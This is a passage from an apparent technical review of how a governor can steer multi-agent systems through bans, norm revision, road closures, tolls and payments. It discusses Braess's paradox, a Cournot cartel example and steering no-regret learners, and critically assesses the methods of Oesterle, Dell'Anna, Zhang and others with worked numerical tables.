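The network is trained on the players' rewards, which a governor with no access to utilities does not have. But a governor with its own objective, such as emissions or the number of forbidden states, could train the network to predict that instead. A more serious problem is that the players had finished learning before the test, so they could react to a new wall only according to policies they already had. The test therefore left out the effect Lucas described, that agents change their policies in response to the governor. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their method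 does not account for this.

### Revising rules from recorded behaviour

Some governors only have to choose among a few rules. In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz simulate a German town with 450 streets, where the council can prescribe a navigation service for self-driving cars and a type of traffic control for junctions. It aims to keep the average journey under 2.5 times the ideal time and accidents below four a day. The rules can be combined in 12 ways, and the council can choose a combination separately for each of four situations (day or night, in normal or extreme weather), which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 configurations.

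The program records whether vehicles and junctions follow each rule and whether the town meets its objectives. From these records, it estimates the probability of success when a rule is obeyed, violated or switched off, and revises the rules accordingly:

- If success is most likely without the rule, it drops or relaxes the rule.
- If violations make success more likely, it relaxes the rule.
- If obedience makes success more likely, it may strengthen the rule, replace it or leave it alone.

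This needs no information about anyone's preferences. It also makes use of violations, which a governor with unbreakable bans never sees.

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested two versions of this method on 84 configurations and compared them with three search methods that ignored the records. The table gives the average number of revisions before each search ended. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated average for trying the configurations in random order, which is (84 − *m*)/(*m* + 1) revisions if *m* of them are good enough.

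| Required probability of success | Acceptable configurations | Using the records | Ignoring the records | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 15 | 0.8 and 3.0 | 11 to 18 | 4.3 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 5.1 and 11.9 | 19 to 24 | 8.4 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 65 and 80 | 69 to 89 | 27 |

The records helped a lot when the target was modest. With the hardest target, all five methods took much longer than trying configurations in random order would. They favored small changes, and the two acceptable configurations were unusually far from the others. A council might still prefer small changes, since a random search would repeatedly overhaul the town's traffic rules.

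Each revision also takes time, because the program waits until new observations hardly change its estimates. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that the agents behave consistently during this wait. If they are still adapting, the estimates may describe a temporary reaction or may never settle.

In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) propose rules without testing each one first. They start with records of individual journeys along a ten-kilometre highway, each labelled good or bad. A good journey takes less than 450 seconds and keeps emissions below a limit. Their program then looks for a rule that the bad journeys would have broken and the good ones would not. For example, a rule might forbid a car entering the second kilometre from exceeding 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

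In 100 simulations with 1,500 vehicles each, randomly chosen speed limits classified an average of 54 percent of journeys correctly. The program generated many alternatives by making these rules weaker, stricter or simply different. Most were no improvement, and the average accuracy for each type of revision was between 39 and 45 percent, but the best were almost perfect. The program keeps the alternative that fits the records best, and the revised rules were significantly more accurate than the originals. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding the smallest revision that fits the records perfectly is NP-complete, so the search relies on shortcuts.

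A speed limit that perfectly separates good past journeys from bad ones may still cause congestion once drivers obey it. In the simulations, very strict limits caused traffic jams that slowed down even the drivers who ignored the rules. The accuracy score measures how well a new rule describes behaviour under the old one, so the governor has to enforce the new rule to find out what it does.

Knowing the agents' preferences becomes useful again when the governor adjusts the punishment instead of the rule. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) revises sanctions using some of this knowledge.

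### How many trials a real system allows

The 5 million steps in each run of the dining diplomats would take very different amounts of time in different systems:

| Time per step | Time for 5 million steps |
|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 14 hours |
| 1 second | 58 days |
| 1 minute | 9.5 years |
| 1 day | About 13,700 years |

An electronic platform could therefore complete that many steps, but it could not necessarily test many rules. Oesterle points out that agents may behave chaotically after a rule changes, and the governor sees the real effect only once they have settled down. If drivers need a month to adjust to a road closure, the governor can learn the lasting effects of only 12 closures a year, however many cars it counts. Oesterle concludes that a governor therefore gets fewer samples than reinforcement learning usually needs.

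Small improvements are also hard to detect. Suppose a new rule reduces violations from 5 percent of steps to 4 percent. The governor needs about 6,700 independent observations under each rule for an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Reductions in rare disasters are even harder to detect, because a market that crashes once in ten years provides almost no evidence about which rule prevents crashes.

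The governor can save trials by considering fewer restrictions. With three agents and five bannable actions each, the smart home has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 restrictions per state, or about 4.2 million across its 128 states. If the governor has to treat all agents alike, 4,096 remain. If it also considers only the window and the heating, both in describing the state and in choosing bans, 16 remain, but the designer has to know in advance that those are the controls that matter.

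A governor that learns by trial also makes mistakes that affect real people. Oesterle argues that a governor needs a sensible policy from its first day, because the agents have to accept it. If the transitions are known, the governor can start with the worst-case rule from the smart home and try only restrictions that keep the system in its safe set. It can then learn which of these restrictions leaves agents better able to get things done, without causing violations while it learns. If the transitions are unknown, the governor can't rule out violations this way, and a simulator helps only if the simulated agents adapt as the real ones would.

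Frequent rule changes can make agents harder to predict. Lucas argues that outsiders can forecast how people will respond to a policy only if both understand it similarly, so he recommends clear rules announced in advance. But Oesterle notes that a reinforcement-learning governor's restrictions are hard to interpret and can change unpredictably. A governor that announced each rule and kept it in force long enough for agents to adjust would learn more slowly at first, but it would have a better chance of measuring their response to the rule rather than to uncertainty about what the governor will do next.

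## When does removing options improve the outcome, and when does it backfire?

After a ban, agents adjust to each other's new choices as well as to the ban, so they may end up better or worse off. Oesterle illustrates both outcomes with two small games. In each game, two agents each choose *a*, *b* or *c*, and the governor wants the highest total payoff. Both games treat the two agents alike, so the tables show only one agent's payoff.

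In this game, a ban helps:

| Agent's action | Other plays *a* | Other plays *b* | Other plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *c* | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If both agents play *b*, each gets 2, but either could get 3 by switching to *c*. Both therefore end up playing *c*, for a total of 2. If the governor bans *c*, both play *b* and the total rises to 4. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other but both do worse if both do it, with a useless third action, *a*, added. Since *a* never gives an agent more than *b*, the ban leaves only one sensible choice, although it removes only a third of each agent's actions.

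In the other game, the same ban does harm:

| Agent's action | Other plays *a* | Other plays *b* | Other plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| *c* | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Here, both agents playing *c* is an equilibrium with a total of 8. If the governor bans *c*, the best the agents can do is both play *b*, for a total of 4.

This game has a second equilibrium, which Oesterle overlooks in presenting it as a game where no ban can help. If both agents play *a*, each gets 1, and an agent that switches alone gets 0. If the agents are stuck there, banning *a* raises their total from 2 to 8. So whether a ban helps can depend on which equilibrium the agents are in.

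### Which bans can help

Oesterle judges a restriction by the worst equilibrium it leaves, because the governor cannot choose which equilibrium the agents reach. A restriction can improve the worst outcome only if it removes an action that some agent uses in the worst equilibrium before the restriction.

The proof is short. Let *a*\* be the worst equilibrium, *A* the original set of actions and *R* the smaller set that the governor allows. Before the ban, no agent gains by switching alone:

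$$u_i(a^*) \ge u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } a_i' \in A$$

If *R* still contains all the actions in *a*\*, then *a*\* is still an equilibrium, because the inequality holds for every original alternative and *R* adds no new ones. The worst equilibrium after the ban therefore cannot be better than *a*\*.

The same argument applies to any equilibrium agents have settled into. To be sure of moving them out of it, the governor has to ban something they are doing. The governor can see their actions, so it can apply this rule without knowing their utilities. But the rule only excludes bans that cannot help, and the remaining bans may still do harm.

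Banning an action that nobody uses can also make the outcome worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, nobody plays *b* in equilibrium. But if the governor bans *b*, it becomes an equilibrium for both agents to play *a*, for a total of 0, because an agent that switches alone to *c* also gets 0. Before the ban, either agent would have switched to *b*.

Banning actions doesn't change a game's equilibria if those actions are never a best response to anything the other player might do, according to a standard result in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024). Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. But a governor that doesn't know the payoffs can't tell such an action from one that agents would use if circumstances changed.

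### Braess's paradox

The best-known example of a helpful ban is a road closure. Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can make every journey slower, and closing that road reverses the effect. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives a simple version. Drivers travel from one town to another by either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes one hour and a narrow road that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of all drivers using it. Half the drivers choose each route, so everyone's journey takes 1 + ½ = 1.5 hours.

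Now suppose the government builds a link that takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. A narrow road never takes more than an hour, so the new route is never slower than the old ones. Everyone takes it, both narrow roads fill up, and the journey takes 2 hours. No driver can save time by going back to a wide road, because a wide road also takes an hour. If the government closes the link, the journey takes 1.5 hours again.

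The effect depends on the amount of traffic. With half as many drivers, the journey takes 1 hour with the link and 1.25 hours without it, so closing the link would slow everyone down. In this network, closing it helps only if traffic is between two thirds and twice the original amount. Above that range, the narrow roads are so crowded that nobody uses the link anyway.

Oesterle trained a reinforcement-learning governor on a network of the same shape. The governor observed the travel times on the five roads, chose which roads to close, and was rewarded for shorter average journeys. The drivers always took the fastest open route. The governor learned to close the link, which reduced the average journey from about 17 time steps to about 15. These figures fit a network in which a narrow road takes 2 steps plus 6 times the share of traffic on it, a wide road takes 10, and the link takes 1. The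 journey then takes 8 + 1 + 8 = 17 steps with the link open and 5 + 10 = 15 with it closed.

The governor could learn this without knowing anyone's utility because it could measure its objective directly. However, the task was easy because only 15 combinations of open roads leave a way through, so the governor could have tried each one instead of training for 500,000 steps. The drivers also followed a fixed rule, so none of them tried to influence what the governor learned.

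*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) describes the paradox as neither rare nor anomalous and cites observations in New York, Boston and Seoul. In a more cautious review of the research, Oesterle reports that large random networks very probably suffer from the paradox at some carefully chosen level of traffic, but that it seems much less likely at a randomly chosen level. The second finding matters more to a governor, which has to work with the traffic it has.

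### Which roads to close

Oesterle combines two Braess networks so that they share some roads. One group of drivers travels from junction 0 to junction 3, and another from A to B. The link runs between junctions 1 and 2, and a wide road runs directly from 0 to 2. The table gives the equilibrium travel times when one group makes up all the traffic:

| Closed | Drivers from 0 to 3 | Drivers from A to B |
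|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 25 |
| The link | 15 | 26 |
| The wide road | 17 | 25 |
| Both | 18 | 24 |

The governor should close only the link when most drivers are going from 0 to 3, and both roads when most are going from A to B. Making either choice permanent would leave the other group worse off than if every road were open, so the governor has to watch the traffic and change the closures when demand changes.

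The figures for drivers from A to B also show how trial and error can fail. Suppose the governor closes one road at a time and keeps the closure only if journeys become faster. Closing the link alone makes them slower, and closing the wide road alone makes no difference, so the governor keeps neither closure and never discovers that closing both roads makes journeys faster.

Trying every combination of closures soon becomes impractical, since 20 roads have about a million. Roughgarden shows that even a planner who knows exactly how traffic affects each road has no efficient algorithm for detecting the paradox unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. In the worst networks, which have *n* junctions and very uneven congestion, closing the right *n*/2 − 1 roads makes journeys *n*/2 times faster. Oesterle cites Roughgarden's proof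 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result closer than a factor of *n*/2 to the best closure, and leaving every road open already achieves that factor.

The possible loss is much smaller if the travel time on each road rises in proportion to its traffic, with or without a fixed time added. Roughgarden's bounds imply that leaving every road open then makes journeys at most a third longer than under the best closures. The simple Braess network reaches this limit, since journeys take 2 hours with every road open and 1.5 hours with the best closure. Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues (2012) find in *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games* that choosing closures is also hard when only the worst road on a route matters, as it might for data sent through a computer network.

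Checking whether the paradox could ever occur in a network is much easier. *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo, 2026) does this using only the map. The paradox cannot occur if the network is "series-parallel", meaning that it can be built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side. The two original routes form such a network, but once the link between them is added, the network is no longer series-parallel. For a network with *m* roads, the check takes time proportional to at most *m*². A governor that knows nothing about travel times can use it to rule out the paradox. If the network fails the check, the paradox is possible but not certain, and the governor still has to find out whether closing a road would help at the current level of traffic.

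### A cap on output that creates a cartel

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) compares Braess's paradox to the Prisoner's Dilemma and to price competition between two firms. In each case, the agents would all be better off if they could collude, or if somebody forced them to be less selfish. Collusion among drivers to avoid a link harms nobody else, but collusion between firms raises prices for their customers.

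Oesterle's thesis and *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, by Oesterle and Sharon, both use an example in which two firms make the same product at a cost of 12 per unit and decide how much to produce. The price is 120 minus their total output. If the other firm produces *q*, a firm earns most by producing 54 − *q*/2. Both firms therefore produce 36, the price is 48, and each firm makes a profit of 36 × 36 = 1,296.

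If the governor bans any output above 27, both firms produce exactly 27, because each would like to produce more. The price rises to 66, and each firm's profit rises to 27 × 54 = 1,458. Oesterle and Sharon consider this a very strong case for restrictions because both firms gain.

But their calculation leaves out the buyers. Economists measure what buyers gain by their surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Here it is half the square of total output. The table also includes the opposite restriction, a ban on producing less than 45:

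| Restriction | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 48 | 1,296 | 2,592 | 5,184 |
| At most 27 | 27 | 66 | 1,458 | 1,458 | 4,374 |
| At least 45 | 45 | 30 | 810 | 4,050 | 5,670 |

Buyers lose more from the cap than the firms gain, so total surplus falls by 810. A total output of 54 is also what the two firms would choose if they formed a cartel to maximise joint profit. Each firm would normally be tempted to cheat on such an agreement by producing more, but the governor's ban prevents this. A governor that also cared about buyers could use the same power to force output up.

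The mathematics is correct, but the example defines social welfare as the sum of the agents' utilities, and only the firms are agents. Losses to anyone else therefore don't affect the governor's score.

### An algorithm that needs to know the payoffs

Oesterle and Sharon also developed an algorithm for finding the best ban when agents choose a number, such as a quantity, and the same ban has to apply to everyone. Oesterle's thesis calls it AROGU. It relies on an "oracle", a function that returns the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff under any given restriction:

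1. Start with every action allowed and ask the oracle for the worst equilibrium.
2. For each action that an agent uses in this equilibrium, create a new restriction that also bans a small interval around it.
3. Ask the oracle for the worst equilibrium under each new restriction, and keep a record of the best restriction so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new restriction until no actions are left to ban.

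The algorithm can ignore bans that leave the worst equilibrium intact, because they cannot improve on it. Oesterle and Sharon prove that the algorithm finds an optimal restriction if the intervals are small enough and every restriction leaves at least one equilibrium.

The number of restrictions to check could grow exponentially with the range of actions. In experiments with the two firms, it grew only with the square of the range. A curve fitted to these results implies about 98,000 calls to the oracle for the firms described above.

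For these firms, the theoretical optimum bans outputs between 27 and 54 but allows anything higher, so it restricts them much less than a cap at 27. However, if one firm produces 27, the other earns 1,458 by producing either 27 or 54. One firm producing 54 and the other 27 is therefore also an equilibrium, as Oesterle and Sharon's formula confirms, and total profit there is only 2,187, compared with 2,592 without a ban. Extending the ban slightly above 54 removes this equilibrium.

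A more serious limitation is that the oracle calculates equilibria from the agents' utilities, which the governor cannot see in the original problem. Oesterle acknowledges that the method requires exact knowledge of the agents' rewards, and Oesterle and Sharon leave unknown utilities to future work.

In one demonstration in the thesis, a governor watches two firms until their outputs settle, estimates the price and cost parameters, and then imposes a ban. This is a form of preference inference, and it works because the governor already knows what kind of profit function the firms have. In this model, each firm's output settles at a third of the difference between the maximum price and the unit cost. An output of 36 therefore implies a difference of 108, and the best cap is a quarter of that, or 27.

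The same reasoning fails if the firms don't behave as the model assumes. If they have already formed a cartel and produce 27 each, for example, the governor would infer a difference of 81 and set the cap at 20.25. That cap would reduce each firm's profit from 1,458 to about 1,367 and hurt buyers too.

A governor could instead use the real agents as its oracle by imposing each restriction and waiting to see where they settle. If each trial took a month, 98,000 trials would take more than 8,000 years. Intervals five times as wide would still require about 4,000 trials. The governor would also see only the equilibrium the agents happened to reach, which might not be the worst one.

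### Why actions do not reveal welfare

A governor that sees only actions could not tell whether its bans made the agents better off, even with unlimited time for trials. A bonus that depends only on what the other agent does never affects an agent's choices, as with the hunters in the Stag Hunt. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 2 more whenever the other plays *c*. Both agents still play *c* without a ban and *b* when the governor bans *c*, so the governor sees the same actions. But when both play *c*, each now gets 3 instead of 1, so the ban lowers the total payoff from 6 to 4 instead of raising it from 2 to 4.

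The governor sees exactly the same actions in both cases, and no further experiments with bans could distinguish them.

Travel time is a good observable substitute for welfare in Braess's simple network, because closing the link saves every driver the same half hour. The governor still assumes that drivers care about little besides travel time, and a driver who used the link to stop at a shop might prefer to keep it open.

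The choice is harder in the market with two firms. The governor can see prices and quantities, but it needs to know the firms' costs to calculate profits, and what buyers would have paid at other prices to calculate their surplus. Nor can it determine from behaviour alone which objective to choose. The cap at 27 looks like a success if the objective is high revenue, because each firm's revenue rises from 1,728 to 1,782, but it looks like a failure if the objective is a low price.

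### When agents need to act differently

Because a uniform ban cannot assign drivers to different roads, a closure may bring no benefit. Oesterle and Sharon also present Braess's paradox as a game between two agents, in which *a* and *c* are the original routes and *b* uses the link. The table again shows one agent's payoff:

| Agent's route | Other takes *a* | Other takes *b* | Other takes *c* |
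|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *b* | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| *c* | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without a ban, both agents play *b* and get 1 each. If the governor bans *b*, they can get 2 each by taking different routes, but the ban doesn't determine which agent takes which route. If each agent chooses by tossing a coin, they choose the same route half the time and get 1 each on average, the same as without the ban. This is also an equilibrium, because neither route is better against an opponent who tosses a coin. Oesterle and Sharon consider only equilibria without randomisation, so they count the ban as a certain improvement.

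The problem is less serious on a real road network with many drivers. If one route becomes crowded, some of them have a reason to switch to the other.

The highest total in this game is 5, which requires one agent to play *b* while the other plays *a* or *c*. No uniform ban can achieve this, because it would have to leave both agents free to play *b*, and then both would. The governor could force the outcome by allowing each agent only one action, but it would need to know the payoffs to choose those actions, and one agent would get all 5 while the other got 0.

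Oesterle notes that uniform bans suit problems in which everyone should do the same thing, such as keeping a steady speed in heavy traffic. To make agents act differently from one another, the governor can attach a condition to the rule. For example, it could reserve a motorway for journeys of more than 20 miles, a rule that applies to everyone but keeps short journeys on other roads.

A governor can also limit how many agents take an action without deciding which ones. Oesterle simulates drivers choosing between two car parks with ten spaces each. One is slightly closer to where most of them want to go, so too many drive there and the road to it becomes congested. The drivers do best on average when the governor closes four of the spaces in the closer car park, and worse when it closes none or all ten. Since the simulation specifies the drivers' utilities, Oesterle could compare the results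 directly. A real city could measure driving times and walking distances, but it would have to decide how many minutes of driving are worth a minute of walking.

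## Can payments steer agents whose utilities are unknown?

A ban stops an agent however much it wants the forbidden action, but a payment has to be large enough to outweigh what the action is worth to the agent. Suppose the governor of the smart home charges 3 euros for each evening of heating. A tenant who would pay at most 2 euros for a warm evening leaves the heating off, while one who would pay up to 8 turns it on and pays the charge. The governor therefore seems to need to know what warmth is worth to each tenant, and Oesterle's objection to payments rests on this.

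But a governor can also change a payment and watch how the agents respond. Several methods use these responses to find out how large a payment is enough, and some reach the governor's goal without learning what the agents want.

### Finding a payoff difference with rising payments

Suppose an evening with heating is worth 3.70 euros more to a tenant than an evening without it. The governor doesn't know this figure. It offers a payment for leaving the heating off, raises it by 1 euro each evening until the tenant accepts, and then tries amounts in between:

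| Evening | Payment offered | Tenant's choice | What the governor knows about the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Heating on | At least 1 |
| 2 | 2.00 | Heating on | At least 2 |
| 3 | 3.00 | Heating on | At least 3 |
| 4 | 4.00 | Heating off | Between 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 3.50 | Heating on | Between 3.50 and 4 |
| 6 | 3.75 | Heating off | Between 3.50 and 3.75 |

Each further evening halves the range, so five more evenings narrow it to less than a cent. Watching without paying would never have revealed the figure, because the tenant would have turned the heating on every evening.

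As with the hunters in the Stag Hunt, the governor learns only how much more an agent values one option than another, here measured in money. If one tenant would give up 8 euros for warmth and another only 2, the first may feel the cold more or may just be richer. The governor can still steer both tenants with payments, but it can't add up their welfare from these amounts.

The table assumes that the tenant reacts only to the current offer, but many learning programs do not. Researchers often assume instead that agents are no-regret learners, which in the long run do at least as well, on average, as if they had always taken their best single action. An agent's regret is the total by which it falls short of that standard. One common learning method makes an action more likely the more it would have earned in total so far. If the tenant used this method, heating would be 370 euros ahead after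 100 evenings without payments. If the governor then offered 5 euros an evening, leaving the heating off would close that gap by only 1.30 euros an evening, so it would take 285 evenings to become the more likely choice. A governor that waited a month would wrongly conclude that 5 euros was too little.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, solve this problem by treating the payments as a contest between governor and agent. The governor divides a fixed total among the agent's actions. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent took and raises the others, while the agent shifts towards the actions with the highest combined utility and payment. The average payments approach the point where they exactly offset the differences in utility, making all actions equally attractive. For example, if heating is worth 0.37 more to the agent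 than leaving it off, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1, the average payments approach 0.815 for heating and 1.185 for leaving it off. The governor calculates its adjustments from the agent's actions alone, without knowing the utilities.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, keep the simpler search but give each test a label that the agent can see. They assume that the agent learns separately under each label and that its regret after *N* rounds is at most *C*√*N*, for a known constant *C*. The search then works as follows:

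1. Start with the range from 0 to 1.
2. Offer a payment a quarter of the way along the range for many rounds, and then, under a new label, one three quarters of the way along.
3. If the agent takes the paid action in at least three quarters of the rounds, conclude that the difference is at most slightly above the payment. If it does so in at most a quarter of them, conclude that the difference is at least slightly below it. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.
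4. Narrow the range and repeat.

At least one of the two tests must give an answer, because the difference cannot be close to both payments. Each repetition shortens the range by at least a sixth. Even with *C* = 1, the lowest value Yorulmaz and Başar allow, each of the first two tests takes 256 rounds. By their formulas, narrowing the range to a tenth of the scale can take about 130,000 rounds for one action, and narrowing it to a hundredth about 15 million. An electronic platform could run that many rounds, but someone making one offer per evening could not.

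With several agents, the governor in both methods studies one agent at a time and pays each of the others to take a prescribed action. A payment of 2 is always enough, because no utility difference exceeds 1. The governor repeats the process for every combination of the others' actions, which in a single state of the smart home makes 3 × 36 = 108 separate learning problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that any method for learning all the utilities needs a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to the number of joint actions. They also show that the lowest possible total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

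Part of Oesterle's objection still applies because of the fixed scale. The governor doesn't need to know what each agent wants, but it needs an upper limit, measured in money, on what any of them would give up. If one agent is rich enough to ignore a payment of 2, it will not keep its action fixed, and the estimates for the others will be wrong.

### Promises that cost almost nothing

A governor that already knows which outcome it wants can often skip the learning. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, use promises that agents rarely collect. Suppose the two hunters in the Stag Hunt have settled on hare, and the governor wants them to hunt stag together. It promises each hunter 0.1 for hunting stag, and another 3 if the other hunter goes after hare. A hunter's payoffs become:

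| Hunter's choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 | 0 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 |
| Hare | 0 | 1 |

Stag is now the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Once both have switched, the governor pays each of them only 0.1. To set these payments, it needed to know only the target and that no two payoffs differ by more than 3.

The small bonus determines how reliably agents comply. An agent loses at least 0.1 each time it departs from the target, compared with always following it. If its total regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, it can depart in at most 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. A smaller bonus saves money but permits more departures. For learners whose regret grows with √*T* over *T* rounds, the best compromise makes both the average payment and the share of departures shrink in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/4), so halving both takes 16 times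 as many rounds.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that the total payment still has to keep growing. With any fixed budget, agents can take the money in the few rounds when the governor offers a lot, return to their old equilibrium when it runs out, and still have little regret.

A target becomes this cheap only if it is already an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, an agent gains 1 by switching from *b* to *c* when the other plays *b*. To keep both agents at *b*, the governor would have to keep paying each of them more than 1 in every round. Zhang, Farina and colleagues assume that the governor knows the game and can therefore tell whether a target is an equilibrium. A governor without this knowledge could try a target and see whether agents stay there as it lowers the bonus, though some attempts would fail.

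When the game is unknown, Zhang, Chen and colleagues first learn the agents' utilities and then calculate which outcome is worth most to the governor after payments. They add a little to each payment to cover errors in the estimates. The governor's average result falls short of the best possible one by an amount that again shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/4). Their calculation allows permanent payments if the outcome is worth the expense.

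Games with several moves are harder to steer because the governor sees only the moves agents make, not what they would have done elsewhere. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, no fixed limit on individual payments is enough to steer agents in every such game. Yorulmaz and Başar combine learning and steering in these games, using only the observed outcomes. With their method, the average payment over *T* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/8), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds.

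### Tolls without a model of the traffic

Road tolls are payments from the agents rather than to them. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) considers an authority that wants a certain amount of traffic on each road, for example less near hospitals and schools. The authority knows the road map and how many drivers travel between each pair of places. It doesn't know how traffic affects the travel time on each road, so it cannot calculate how drivers will respond to a toll.

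Their method keeps a region of guesses, each of which combines a delay function for every road with a set of tolls. At each step, it examines the guess at the centre:

1. If the guess contradicts itself, because its own delay functions imply that its tolls would miss the target, the method discards it along with all guesses that fail the same comparison between routes.
2. If the guess is consistent, the authority charges its tolls and waits for traffic to settle. If the traffic matches the target, the search is over.
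3. If it does not match, some drivers must have taken a route that the guess rates as worse than an alternative. The method discards every guess with that error.

These cuts never remove the true delay functions paired with tolls that work. They shrink the region fast enough that the number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If delays rise linearly with traffic, the authority can reach the target exactly.

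An authority may be able to steer traffic with tolls without learning the roads' delay functions. On a network with only one road, for instance, traffic is the same whatever the delay function, so no toll could reveal the function, and the authority doesn't need to know it.

The number of trials can still be a practical obstacle. When delays are linear and all drivers make the same trip, a faster method from Bhaskar and colleagues takes roughly *m*² trials on a network with *m* roads. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 400 trials for 20 roads, or 33 years if traffic needs a month to settle after each change. On series-parallel networks, roughly *m* trials are enough, which would take under two years for the same number of roads.

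Bhaskar and colleagues also assume that every driver weighs tolls against time in the same way. *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022) allows drivers' values of time and their trips to vary, and its planner adjusts tolls using only the past traffic totals on each road.

### Closing roads or charging for them

Oesterle's thesis compares the two instruments directly, on a simulated network with 59 junctions. One governor closed a road. The other used an existing rule called Δ-tolling, which updates the toll τ on each road as follows:

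$$\tau_{\text{new}} = R \cdot d \cdot (\text{current delay} - \text{delay when empty}) + (1-R)\,\tau_{\text{old}}$$

*R* controls how fast tolls change, and *d* describes how steeply congestion rises with traffic. The rule requires no information about drivers' preferences.

Over ten runs, both governors cut the average journey by about 3 percent compared with leaving every road open and free, but they differed in whose journeys became longer or shorter. Oesterle gave each driver a value of money from 0 to 5, meaning how much travel time a unit of toll was worth to them. This value had practically no effect on travel time with the road closure, but with tolls each additional unit lengthened a driver's journey by 0.74 time steps. A driver at the top of the range would travel about 3.7 steps longer than one who ignored tolls, on a journey that averaged about 17.

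Oesterle considers this unfair, particularly if it makes journeys depend on wealth. But a high value of money might also mean that a driver is in no hurry, in which case a toll usefully leaves the faster road to drivers in a hurry. The governor cannot distinguish a poor driver from a patient one by watching which road they take. The effect can also reverse with the size of the network. On a second family of networks, built from overlapping versions of Braess's paradox, tolls lengthened the journeys of drivers with high values of money in the smaller networks and of those with low values in the larger ones.

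The similar savings are weak evidence about which instrument works better in general. Oesterle searched random networks for one where closing a single road helps, and chose the amount of traffic to suit it. The closure governor was also given the best closure in advance, while the toll governor had to adjust its charges as it went. On the second family of networks, closures beat tolls by a few percentage points, but Oesterle again supplied the best closures. A governor that had to find them itself would face the search problem described in the previous section.

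The comparison also put tolls at a disadvantage because Δ-tolling charges only for delay above the empty-road time, so it can never charge for a road whose travel time is constant. The harmful link in Braess's paradox is such a road, and the rule can discourage its use only through tolls on the roads leading to it. A governor that could charge for the link directly would do better. In the simple version of the paradox, when drivers split evenly between the two original routes, each of those routes takes 1.5 hours and the route over the link takes 1 hour. A toll worth half an hour would therefore keep drivers off the link, except for those who care less about money.

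Oesterle also reports that tolls do much worse if drivers' costs include what they pay, and describes the tolls as an additional reward that the governor has to invest. That description seems mistaken, because drivers pay tolls to the governor, so limited funds would be a problem only if it paid bonuses instead. The governor could return the toll revenue to all drivers in equal shares, and each would still have the same reason to avoid a tolled road.

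### Searching for what is best for the group

A governor can tell when it has reached a target flow or equilibrium, but it has no such test when its goal is the best outcome for the agents themselves. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, try to construct one from the agents' behaviour. Their governor can adjust a rule that turns the agents' actions into outcomes, such as a pricing formula. Under each version of the rule, it observes what the agents choose as the limits on their actions vary, then checks whether any utility functions exist for which all these choices would maximise the group's total utility.

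This check is a set of linear inequalities. If they have no solution, the "Pareto gap" measures how far they are from having one. The governor tests small random changes to the rule and moves it in the direction that shrinks the gap. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that this process converges to the rule with the smallest gap. They assume that agents play an equilibrium in each of a series of separate games, and that the agents' utilities are smooth, rise with the outcome and show diminishing returns.

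Snow and Krishnamurthy conclude that a gap of zero means the outcome is socially optimal. This looks too strong, because a gap of zero shows only that *some* utilities would make the observed behaviour best for the group, and the agents may have different ones. Like any test based on actions, theirs cannot detect hidden bonuses like those that made a ban harmful in the previous section.

Other recent work goes back to estimating preferences, but assumes that the governor knows their general form and only has to find some parameters. The method in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) alternates between payments chosen to provoke informative responses and payments that would be best if the current estimates were right. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) shows that the first kind is necessary because the governor learns only from responses that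 vary smoothly with the payment. If a tenant has turned the heating off, for example, a higher charge reveals nothing more. The governor's average shortfall from the best payments still approaches zero over time, provided that agents respond optimally to each payment.

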